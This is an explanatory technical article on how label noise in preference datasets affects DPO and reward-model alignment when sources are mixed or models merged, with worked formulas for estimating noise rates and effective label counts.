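# Preference noise when datasets are mixed or models are merged for alignment

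## What preference labels are and how noise gets into them

To align a language model with human preferences, developers have annotators, either people or other language models, compare two answers to the same prompt and label the one they judge better. Training then shifts the model towards answers like the preferred ones. A prompt with its two answers and label is called a *preference pair*. The labels are often unreliable. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) gathered published figures and reported that 20 to 40% of labels contradict a more trusted judge, such as a domain expert.

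A developer often has several such datasets, made by different people under different instructions. The developer can mix them into one training set, or train a separate model on each and then average the models' weights, which is called *model merging*. Whether label noise accumulates in the process, as some recent papers argue, depends on the kind of noise and the method of combining. A *source* is one preference dataset, made by one group of annotators or one judge model under one set of instructions. A *pool* is a single training set made by mixing several sources. A *flip* is a label that marks as preferred the answer that is worse by some stated standard, and the *noise rate* ε is the share of labels in a source or pool that are flips.

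### One pair, from label to trained model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. In one, MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other takes 53 words and leaves the choice to the recipient's taste. The annotators disagreed about which was better. Suppose the label in the training set marks the short answer as preferred.

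Training needs a rule that connects such labels to the quality of the answers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward r, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for video games and simulated robots this way. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compares the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

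A *reward model* is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one score. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all pairs, where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other one. On the necklace pair, each training step widens the gap between the short answer's score and the long one's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

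Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the exact solution of that reinforcement-learning problem: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales. The same equation, solved for r, expresses an answer's reward through the probabilities that the two models give it. The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

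L(θ) = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained, with weights θ, assigns to answer y. The *reference model* π_ref is a fixed model, normally the one training starts from, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the trained model close to it. The term β log(π_θ/π_ref) serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward.

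Each gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. Both changes are multiplied by σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂ is the implicit reward. This weight equals the probability the model currently assigns to the opposite label. It starts at one half because the trained model and the reference model are identical at first. If training on other pairs then leads the model to favour the short necklace answer by a reward gap of 2, a label for the short answer has a weight of 0.12 and a label for the long answer has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. DPO therefore gives the most weight to labels that contradict what the model has learned so far, which speeds up the correction of the model's mistakes but also increases the damage from wrong labels.

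Developers usually report the result as a *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to another model's. The other model is most often the same model before preference training, and in that case a win rate of 50% means the judge found no overall gain from the training. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge, and *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4-Turbo. The win rate also depends on the judge's own standard, so a judge that favors long answers would give a lower score to a model that had learned brevity from the necklace pair.

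### Mistakes, close calls and conflicting criteria

Researchers use the word "noise" for three things that affect training differently. The simplest is mistakes. An annotator might prefer the short answer but click on the long one, stop reading halfway, or overlook a factual error. *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey of annotator disagreement in language research, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. It also cites evidence that some annotators choose labels to raise their pay.

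Part of that inconsistency may come from close calls. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a careful annotator may choose one today and the other tomorrow without making an error either time. *Criteria conflict* occurs when sources tell their annotators to judge by different standards. If one source's instructions call for thorough answers and another's call for concise ones, their annotators will order the necklace answers in opposite ways, and both groups will be consistent and correct by their own instructions.

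The Bradley-Terry model already allows for annotators sometimes choosing the answer with the lower true score. Suppose the true gap is 2 in favour of the short answer. The formula predicts that careful annotators will choose the short answer 88% of the time and the long answer 12% of the time, even though the latter labels count as flips against the true order. In DPO, once the trained model's gap reaches 2, each label for the short answer has a weight of 0.12 and each label for the long answer has a weight of 0.88. The total weights on the two sides are then equal (0.88 × 0.12 each), so their effects cancel and training settles at the true gap.

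If mistakes flip a further 10% of labels at random, the short answer receives 80% of the labels and training settles at a gap of 1.4. A true gap of 5 shrinks to 2.1, and no gap can settle above 2.2, because one label in ten is wrong however obvious the better answer is. The answers keep their order, but the largest gaps shrink the most. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that people make errors at a constant rate even when the difference is extreme. Half of these random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a general version, P′ = (1 − c)P + c/2, where c is the chance of a random answer, fitted to the data. It also points out that Christiano and colleagues gave no reason for choosing 10%.

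A label on a nearly even pair carries less information than a label on a clear one, so a model needs more pairs to learn the same thing from a source full of close calls. Labels on close calls also balance out only on average, over many labels on similar pairs. A training set often has a single label for each pair, and a large model can overfit that label, whether the label was a mistake or the pair was nearly tied.

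The formula allows only one reward per answer, so it cannot represent criteria conflict. Suppose 70% of the labels come from annotators who favour the short answer by a reward gap of 2, and 30% from annotators who favour the long one by the same gap. The short answer then receives 65% of the labels, and training settles at a gap of 0.6, a weak preference for brevity that neither group holds. In *Hummer*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) treated this kind of conflict as a fault in existing datasets. They asked GPT-4 to label a sample of 400 pairs and name the quality behind each choice, then assigned every pair in the dataset to the quality on which its two answers differed most.

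### Disagreement as error and as information

An older tradition treats disagreement between annotators as error. Xu and Jurgens trace its basic method to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 assumed that every item has one true but unobserved label. Each annotator has a table giving the chance of each answer for each possible true label. An algorithm estimates the true labels and these tables together, so annotators who often depart from the likely truth count for less. Majority voting is a cruder form of the same idea. If the sources in a pool share the same true labels and err independently, comparing them exposes the bad labels, and the developer can correct them, remove them, or give less weight to the worst source.

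Aroyo and Welty questioned in 2015 whether a unique truth exists for such tasks, and in 2023 Cabitza and colleagues formalised the alternative as perspectivism, which treats differing labels as information about how people differ. The most direct evidence for preference data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. When they analysed disagreements manually, answer length played a part in 38% of those in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. These shares overlap because one disagreement can have several causes. They also rest on small samples, and when three of the researchers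 sorted 50 new disagreements from each dataset, they agreed only moderately with each other (a Cohen's κ of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

People also differ in how strongly they hold a preference. Imai and colleagues write the probability of a choice as σ(βΔr), where Δr is the reward gap and β is the person's sensitivity to it. Ordinary DPO fixes β, but they let it vary across comparisons. They argue that with a fixed β, many weakly held preferences can outweigh a few strongly held ones. This is a risk in pooled data whenever the largest source also has the most weakly held preferences.

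On this second view, removing minority labels from a pool removes a group's standard along with its mistakes, so developers should instead keep those labels and record each label's source. Keeping every vote is not enough if the model still has to return one score. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and, separately, on all individual votes. Even with all the votes, the models separated the two answers' scores about as sharply when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The balance of opposing labels described above should have pulled the score gaps on disputed pairs towards zero, so that balance does not reliably predict what a large network does with a few votes on each pair.

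Neither position fits every disagreement. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators' demographic traits explain their labels on some tasks, such as judging toxicity, but not consistently on others, such as word similarity. They separate systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, which it could not. In a pool, disagreement that varies by source suggests that the sources used different criteria, and averaging will blur that difference. If disagreement is just as common within each source as between sources, it looks more like mistakes and close calls, and more labels will help.

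### Three ways to simulate noise

To measure the effect of noise, a researcher has to know which labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore simulated the labels. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons, treated its scores as the truth, and generated labels that departed from those scores in controlled ways. They used the three noise models below, where Δ is the true score gap between the better and the worse answer.

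- *Random noise* flips the correct label with a fixed probability ε, whatever Δ is. It stands for slips.
- *Stochastic noise* picks the better answer with probability σ(Δ/γ). A higher temperature γ makes the choices more erratic, and γ = 1 is the plain Bradley-Terry model. Gao and colleagues connect it with aleatoric uncertainty, the variation inherent in human choice.
- *Gaussian noise* adds to each answer's score an error from a normal distribution with standard deviation δ, then picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between two such errors has variance 2δ², so a flip has probability Φ(−Δ/(δ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It stands for epistemic uncertainty, the failure of a judge model to match the people it imitates.

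Worked out for one setting of each, the formulas give these chances of a flip:

| True gap Δ | Random, ε = 0.2 | Stochastic, γ = 1 | Gaussian, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 38% | 36% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 24% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

Random noise corrupts labels on clear and unclear pairs alike, while the other two kinds mostly affect near ties. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used a similar scheme earlier in robotics. It simulated a human teacher who chooses by a Bradley-Terry rule, then flipped the choice with probability ε. This combined close calls and mistakes in one teacher, whereas Gao and colleagues used one kind of noise at a time and left mixtures to later work.

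The settings Gao and colleagues used also show that close calls may make up much of a published noise rate. They needed γ = 0.9 to reach a noise rate of 20% on summaries of Reddit posts, and γ = 1.25 to reach 25%. On dialogues, they needed γ = 0.75 to reach 25% and γ = 1.06 to reach 30%. At γ = 1, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly would therefore have a noise rate of a little over 20% on the summaries and nearly 30% on the dialogues. The exact figures are specific to this reward model and to pairs of answers sampled from one language model, which tend to be close in quality. Still, a reader can learn little about a source from a reported rate of 25% without knowing how many of its pairs were close. Gao and colleagues also found that the three kinds of noise lowered win rates by similar amounts at equal noise rates, which suggests that close calls are not harmless.

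All three formulas assume one true reward, so they cannot represent two sources with different standards, the situation that pooling data is most likely to create.

### Where noise could accumulate

Label noise can build up in three places. When datasets are pooled, flipped labels from every source enter the same training run, along with any conflicts between the sources' criteria. When models are merged, training has already turned the flips in each model's source into changes in its weights. Merging averages or adds the models' *task vectors* (each model's weights after training minus its weights before), including the errors they contain. In successive rounds of training, a model that has learned from flipped labels can influence the next round by writing the answers for new pairs or by serving as the reference model.

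The phrase "preference noise accumulation" comes from work on merging models. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then merged them. They describe noise accumulation as a special problem of alignment that grows as more models are merged, citing Gao and colleagues. That study trained on summaries and on dialogues separately, without merging models or pooling sources. It supports the claim that noisy labels harm alignment, but it did not test whether the harm grows when models or sources are combined.

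Yang and colleagues also merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 models, with and without a step that masks unusually large or small weight changes, and used the difference in performance as a measure of accumulated noise. The difference grew with the number of models. Label noise is one possible reason for outlying weights, but the larger merges also added models trained with different hyperparameters, and the comparison did not vary the noise rate of the labels. The comparison measures how much masking helps, and attributing that benefit to preference noise is an interpretation.

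Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, use "noise accumulation" in a different sense, for errors carried from one round of *iterative DPO* to the next. In this method, each round's model produces the answers for the next round's pairs and also becomes its reference model. DPO measures implicit reward relative to the reference, so a bias learned from flipped labels in one round becomes the starting point of the next, and the loss then keeps the new model close to it. In their main experiments, Fu and Xue flipped 10% of the labels at random, and ordinary iterative DPO did worse in its third round than in its second. However, new flips entered the data in every round, so the decline could have come from inherited errors, new ones, or optimising too long against the same judge.

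## Measuring the noise in each dataset before mixing

Fu and Xue knew the noise rate in their experiments because they flipped the labels themselves. A developer who starts from finished datasets has to estimate the noise rate of each source. The most common method is to have several annotators label the same pairs and count how often they disagree. A developer can also compare the source's labels with those of experts, or with the scores of a reward model trained on other data. When two labels disagree, none of these methods can show which one is wrong.

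### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has one better answer, and that two annotators each choose the worse one with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or when both are wrong, which has probability ε². The agreement rate a is therefore

a = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), and so ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

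An agreement rate of 73% gives an error rate of about 16%, well below the 27% of pairs on which the annotators disagree, because either annotator may have made the mistake. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual agreement on hand-labelled preferences at 60 to 75%, which corresponds to error rates from 28% down to 15%.

If the two annotators have different error rates, the relation becomes 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂), and one agreement rate is not enough to determine both. Three annotators give three agreement rates, which are enough to determine all three error rates. If the first agrees with the second on 80% of pairs and with the third on 75%, while the second and third agree on 70%, their error rates are about 7%, 15% and 21%. This is the simplest case of the Dawid and Skene method.

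The developer can also have the same person judge the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them, which the formula converts to an error rate of 20%. They chose the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the 68% is about 11 percentage points, so the error rate could be from 12% to 31%.

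The formula underestimates noise when some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose half the pairs in a source are obvious and the other half are so close that annotators effectively choose at random. The true noise rate is 25%. Two annotators agree on all the obvious pairs and half of the close ones, or 75% in total, and from this the formula gives an estimate of 15%.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

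Two annotators who overlook the same factual error will agree with each other and both be wrong. If ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 when the errors are independent, 1 when they are identical), the agreement rate becomes

a = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ).

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between two judges' errors, for language-model judges on pairs with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average ρ of 0.21. At that value, 73% agreement means an error rate of 22%. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had a ρ of 0.36 to 0.39, which would raise the error rate at 73% agreement to between 30% and 33%.

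The most accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of the pairs on average, with a ρ of 0.56. Two judges with these values would agree on about 94% of pairs. Someone who assumed independent errors would infer from that agreement an error rate of 3% instead of the true 8%.

Adding more judges helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given 99.99%. Kohli calculated that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The Dawid and Skene method recovered little of the lost accuracy because it estimates each judge's reliability from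 agreement among the judges.

So a developer can't check one dataset against another if the same judge labeled both. The judge's style preferences and the errors it tends to miss will appear in both datasets, and their agreement can look like confirmation. Switching to a judge from another company may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small judges were right on just two-thirds of the pairs.

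Running one judge repeatedly is the weakest check. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on each pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%, yet both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for giving the same verdict on repeated runs. Applying the formula to 95% agreement gives an error rate below 3%, but Qwen 3 8B contradicted the reference label on 17% of pairs in the RewardBench benchmark and more than a third in JudgeBench.

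Repetition averages out only the random part of a judge's behaviour. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability, but the 50-run verdict can itself be biased. Varying the conditions is more useful. When Jha (2026) swapped the order of the answers in *Whose Gold?*, three judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs. One of the judges agreed with its earlier verdict on 47% of pairs when Jha changed only the output format.

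### When annotators judge by different standards

The formula can overestimate the error rate when annotators use different criteria. Suppose that, for pairs like the necklace one, 70% of a source's annotators favour concise answers and 30% favour thorough ones. Two annotators chosen at random agree on such pairs 58% of the time, so the formula returns an error rate of 30% even though nobody has made a mistake.

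Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each will give the same labels when asked again, so repeated labels cannot reveal the difference. To detect it, researchers need to know who made each label and have several items that test each criterion. Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the majority judgement, as it did for harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts in their study.

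Annotators disagree less when they consider the criteria separately. In an experiment on 200 pairs, *DMoERM* had some annotators score five aspects, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. These annotators agreed on the overall preference more often than those who gave it directly.

A developer can test for criteria conflict between two sources by having annotators label the same pairs under each source's instructions. If f is the share of pairs that the two standards order in opposite ways, and slips are equally common on all pairs, the agreement between the sources satisfies

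2a − 1 = (1 − 2f)(1 − 2ε_A)(1 − 2ε_B).

Suppose annotators within each source agree 73% of the time. If the sources share a standard, annotators from different sources should also agree 73% of the time. If they agree only 60% of the time, the standards conflict on about 28% of the pairs.

### What MultiPref's four labels per pair reveal

Few datasets keep enough labels for this test. MultiPref is an exception, because two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 pairs on a five-point scale. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26% of MultiPref's individual labels are ties. *TODO* (2024) reports ties in 29% of the comparisons in a Chatbot Arena release and in 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, where a tie means that GPT-4 gave both answers the same score.

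When a dataset allows only two choices, annotators have to record these ties as preferences. If 26% of pairs were true ties, and annotators chose at random on those and made no mistakes on the rest, they would agree on 87% of pairs. The formula would then give an error rate of 7%, even though there were no errors.

Kaufmann and colleagues drew one of the four labels at random for each pair to imitate an ordinary single-label dataset. A pair that split the annotators three to one then looks the same as a unanimous pair, and it has a one-in-four chance of keeping only the minority label.

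Jha compared the expert and crowd annotators in MultiPref. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time when ties counted as a separate label. The formula can't be used on this figure because it applies only to two-way choices and has no solution for agreement below 50%. Jha then selected the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the two groups chose opposite winners.

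Such reversals could come from mistakes alone, even if experts and crowd workers use the same criteria. If all four annotators made independent errors at a rate of 18 to 20%, the two groups would contradict each other about as often as they actually did. Three judge models agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The crowd's standard may be closer to the judges', or the experts' labels may vary more.

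The reversals don't show up in averages. The six models whose answers appear in MultiPref ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. But DPO trains on individual pairs, so the reversals would still affect it.

### Checking labels against experts or a reward model

If experts never erred, the share of a source's labels that contradict them would equal the noise rate. If the experts have an error rate ε_t of their own, independent of the source's errors, the noise rate is

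ε = ½ [1 − (2a − 1) / (1 − 2ε_t)].

If experts err on 10% of pairs and agree with the source's labels on 73%, the source's noise rate is 21%. A second human label is not necessarily better than the first. When *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relabelled a set of human-verified pairs, language models guided by humans matched the verified labels more often than new human annotators did.

A reward model can check every pair at low cost, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses one to audit existing preference datasets. The same correction applies, with the reward model's error rate as ε_t. A reward model that is right on 70% of pairs contradicts 30% of the labels in a source with no errors, while one that is right on half contradicts half the labels in any source, however noisy. A reward model trained on the source itself, or on labels from the same judge, will tend to repeat the source's errors,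 making the noise estimate too low.

### Published noise rates

The range of 20 to 40% that Gao and colleagues reported comes from a table of results published up to early 2024. It lists 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots. Most of its entries for reward models and AI judges lie between 21 and 42%, and the lowest is 15 to 34%, for AI judges on MT-Bench.

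The human figures of 37% and 19% are probably rates of disagreement rather than error. *MindTailor* (2026) quotes Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, as finding that two humans agreed on about 63% of comparisons with ties included and 81% without. Subtracting these from 100% gives exactly the human figures. With ties left out, 81% agreement means an error rate of about 11%. The annotators may also have been experts rather than crowd workers, since Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as expert judgements.

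Newer judges contradict the human labels less often. Norman and colleagues measured disagreement of 15 to 21% on MT-Bench, 4 to 36% on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, and 4 to 17% on RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B was among the best five judges on MT-Bench but contradicted a third of the labels on JudgeBench, so a judge's error rate on one kind of pair is a poor guide to its error rate on another. If the human labels on MT-Bench are wrong 11% of the time and their errors are independent of the judge's, the best judges' 15% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 6%.

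In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise rate of whole datasets. They used Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags a sample when its label conflicts with a classifier's prediction, and divided the number of flagged samples by the total.

| Dataset | Who made the labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
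| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These percentages are hard to interpret as flip rates. Pan and colleagues work with single answers rather than pairs. Their 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF are about twice the 161,000 pairs that Gao and colleagues count in its training set, so they seem to have treated each preferred answer as good and each rejected answer as bad. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one would then look mislabelled, even though the annotator chose correctly. The 48% for SHP, a dataset of human preferences between written answers, is close to what a classifier would produce if it could not predict the labels at all.

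The table's low figures could also mislead, because they may reflect how predictable the labels are more than how accurate they are. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and a classifier can learn GPT-4's regular biases as easily as its correct decisions, so it would not flag labels that reflect those biases. Pan and colleagues took the low estimates as a reason to treat PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback as nearly clean.

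### A short audit and its sample size

A developer can estimate the noise in each source before mixing with a modest amount of new labelling:

1. Write down the standard for a better answer, including what to do when two answers are close. For a recheck of HH-RLHF, *Elephant in the Room* (2024) told annotators to judge harmlessness and helpfulness first, and to use accuracy, completeness and fluency only when those were roughly equal.
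2. Draw a random sample of pairs from each source, hide the labels and shuffle the order of the answers. Two people who did not work on the source label every pair, with ties allowed, and a third settles their disagreements.
3. Report the ties separately. On the remaining pairs, count how often the source contradicts the settled labels, and correct for the checkers' own errors with the formula above.
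4. Have the checkers label some of the pairs again under the other sources' instructions, and compare the agreement with the rate that the error rates predict.
5. If a judge model made the labels, run it again with the answers in the opposite order. Then use the settled labels to see whether the judges behind different sources are wrong on the same pairs.

The table shows roughly how many pairs, excluding ties, a developer needs to estimate a noise rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The middle column assumes that the checkers make no errors. The last column applies when the developer has no trusted labels and relies on the agreement between two equally accurate, independent annotators.

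| True noise rate | Pairs with trusted labels | Pairs with two ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 90 |
| 20% | 250 | 230 |
| 30% | 320 | 590 |
| 40% | 370 | 2,400 |

Agreement becomes a poor measure at high noise rates because it hardly changes, falling only from 58% to 52% as ε rises from 30% to 40%. Checker errors also increase the number of pairs needed. If checkers are wrong on 10% of pairs, a source with 20% noise needs about 460 pairs instead of 250. Extra votes on the same pair do not count as extra pairs. In tests comparing two sets of answers, Hossain and colleagues found that treating every judge's vote as a separate observation produced a significant result in up to 28% of cases where counting each pair once did not.

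For most sources, 250 to 500 pairs are enough to tell a noise rate of 10% from one of 30%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one source with 20% noise and another with 25%, a developer needs about 1,100 pairs with trusted labels from each.

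## Calculating the noise in the mixed dataset

When a developer mixes several sources, each one contributes flips in proportion to its size. If source i has nᵢ pairs and a noise rate of εᵢ, the pool's noise rate is

ε_pool = (n₁ε₁ + n₂ε₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …).

Suppose source A has 10,000 pairs with a noise rate of 10%, and source B has 50,000 pairs with a noise rate of 40%. A contributes 1,000 wrong labels and B contributes 20,000, so 21,000 of the pool's 60,000 labels are wrong, a rate of 35%. The pool's rate is a weighted average of the sources' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them, however many sources the developer adds. But a model may still learn less from the pool than from A alone.

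### The effective label count

To see why, suppose that all the labels bear on one question, such as whether shorter answers are better, and that both sources share one true order. The comparisons are close, so flawless annotators would choose the shorter answer only slightly more than half the time, with probability ½ + δ. Mistakes then reverse each label with probability ε, independently of the pair and of the other labels. (Here ε counts only mistakes, because δ already allows for close calls.) The shorter answer receives a share of the labels equal to

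(1 − ε)(½ + δ) + ε(½ − δ) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)δ.

A noise rate of ε shrinks a lead of δ to (1 − 2ε)δ. It hardly changes the chance variation, since the number of wins in n labels has a standard deviation of about √n/2 with or without mistakes. The expected lead, n(1 − 2ε)δ, is therefore 2δ(1 − 2ε)√n standard deviations. A set of n(1 − 2ε)² clean labels would give the same result, and this number is called the *effective label count*. Each label counts as 0.64 of a clean one at a noise rate of 10%, 0.25 at 25%, and only 0.04 at 40%.

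If δ = 0.05, flawless annotators choose the shorter answer 55% of the time. In source A, the shorter answer should win about 400 labels more than half. The standard deviation is 50, so this excess is 8 standard deviations. In the pool, the excess should be 900 labels, but the standard deviation is 122, so the excess is only 7.3 standard deviations. Adding B's labels increases the excess, but it increases the standard deviation by a larger proportion. A alone has 6,400 effective labels, and the pool has 60,000 × 0.3² = 5,400.

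The loss comes from counting every label equally. If the developer instead weights each label by 1 − 2ε, where ε is its source's noise rate, a label from A gets a weight of 0.8 and a label from B gets 0.2. The effective label count is then the sum of the two sources' effective counts, 6,400 + 2,000 = 8,400, which is the maximum for any set of weights. With these weights, adding a noisy source can't lower the effective label count, though a source with a noise rate of 50% adds nothing. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights.

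### How much of a noisy source it takes to do harm

Write a for 1 − 2ε of source A and b for 1 − 2ε of source B. If the developer adds m unweighted pairs from B to the n pairs in A, the effective label count is

(na + mb)² / (n + m).

Its slope at m = 0 is a(2b − a), which is negative when b is less than half of a. Adding the first pairs from B therefore does harm if B's noise rate is above 25% plus half of A's. This threshold is 25% when A has no noise, 30% when A's noise rate is 10%, and 35% when it is 20%.

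The harm ends once there are enough poor labels to outweigh the small number of good ones. The count returns to its starting value at m = na(a − 2b)/b², which is 80,000 pairs in the example.

| Pairs added from B | Noise rate of the pool | Effective labels, unweighted | Effective labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 5,400 | 6,600 |
| 20,000 | 30% | 4,800 | 7,200 |
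| 50,000 | 35% | 5,400 | 8,400 |
| 80,000 | 37% | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| 200,000 | 39% | 11,000 | 14,400 |

The pool's noise rate rises with each row of the table, while its unweighted value falls and then recovers, so the noise rate alone is a poor guide to whether mixing helped. Adding only a small sample of B to be safe is a bad compromise here, since 20,000 pairs do more harm than 50,000.

These figures depend heavily on B's noise rate, which an audit of a few hundred pairs measures to within about 5 percentage points. If the true rate is 35%, B starts to help once it has about 18,000 pairs, and the pool of 60,000 is equivalent to 8,800 clean labels. If the rate is 45%, B needs 480,000 pairs to help, and the same pool is equivalent to 2,800 clean labels. For a source near the threshold, an audit of this size is too imprecise to determine whether to add the source unweighted.

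### Comparison with published bounds

Several theoretical results contain the same factor. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate of random flips. They proved that the error in the trained model's parameters is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep the error constant as ε rises, n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is what the effective label count implies. At the pool's 35% that means about 11 times as many pairs as clean data would require. The result applies to a simplified model that is linear in fixed features, and to training pairs that cover those features well. It is also an upper limit with unspecified constants, so it supports the dependence on ε without confirming that the pool in the example is worth exactly 5,400 labels.

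Chowdhury and colleagues assumed a single noise rate, whereas *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) gives each crowd worker a different one. It starts from an older bound by Angluin and Laird, in which the number of labels needed to train a classifier to a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. If the developer assigns examples to workers at random, the same bound holds with the workers' average noise rate in place of η. The unweighted pool is the same case, with sources in place of workers.

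*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026), by contrast, gives a bound in which the number of examples grows only as 1/(1 − 2η). The two bounds measure error differently. A model that orders a share u of pairs wrongly contradicts η + (1 − 2η)u of the noisy labels, so its excess error on those labels is (1 − 2η)u, which is smaller than its true error u. The 2026 bound limits this excess error, and converting it to a limit on true error introduces the factor by which the two bounds differ.

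The weighted count also has a counterpart in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, where Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) described a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a worker answers correctly. Since p = 1 − ε, q is the average of (1 − 2ε)², which in the example is 8,400/60,000 = 0.14. They proved that the number of labels needed on each item grows as 1/q, and that their algorithm achieves this rate by inferring each worker's reliability from the answers, which an ordinary majority vote can't do.

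Weighting labels by worker reliability helps most when a few workers are reliable and many are careless. Suppose a tenth of the workers are always right and the rest guess. Then 1,000 labels are as informative as 100 clean ones if they are weighted correctly, but only as informative as 10 if they are unweighted. Karger and colleagues had several workers label each item, but a preference pair often has only one label, so a developer would have to audit each source to learn its reliability.

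### Where the simple count is too optimistic

Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, asked which datasets to combine when their noise rates differ and the learner treats all examples equally. For the simpler problem of estimating how often a coin lands heads, they proved that their error bound is smallest when the learner adds datasets from cleanest to noisiest, up to some point, and uses each one whole or not at all. The table above shows a similar pattern, in that using part of B is worse than using none and, past the low point, adding more of B always helps.

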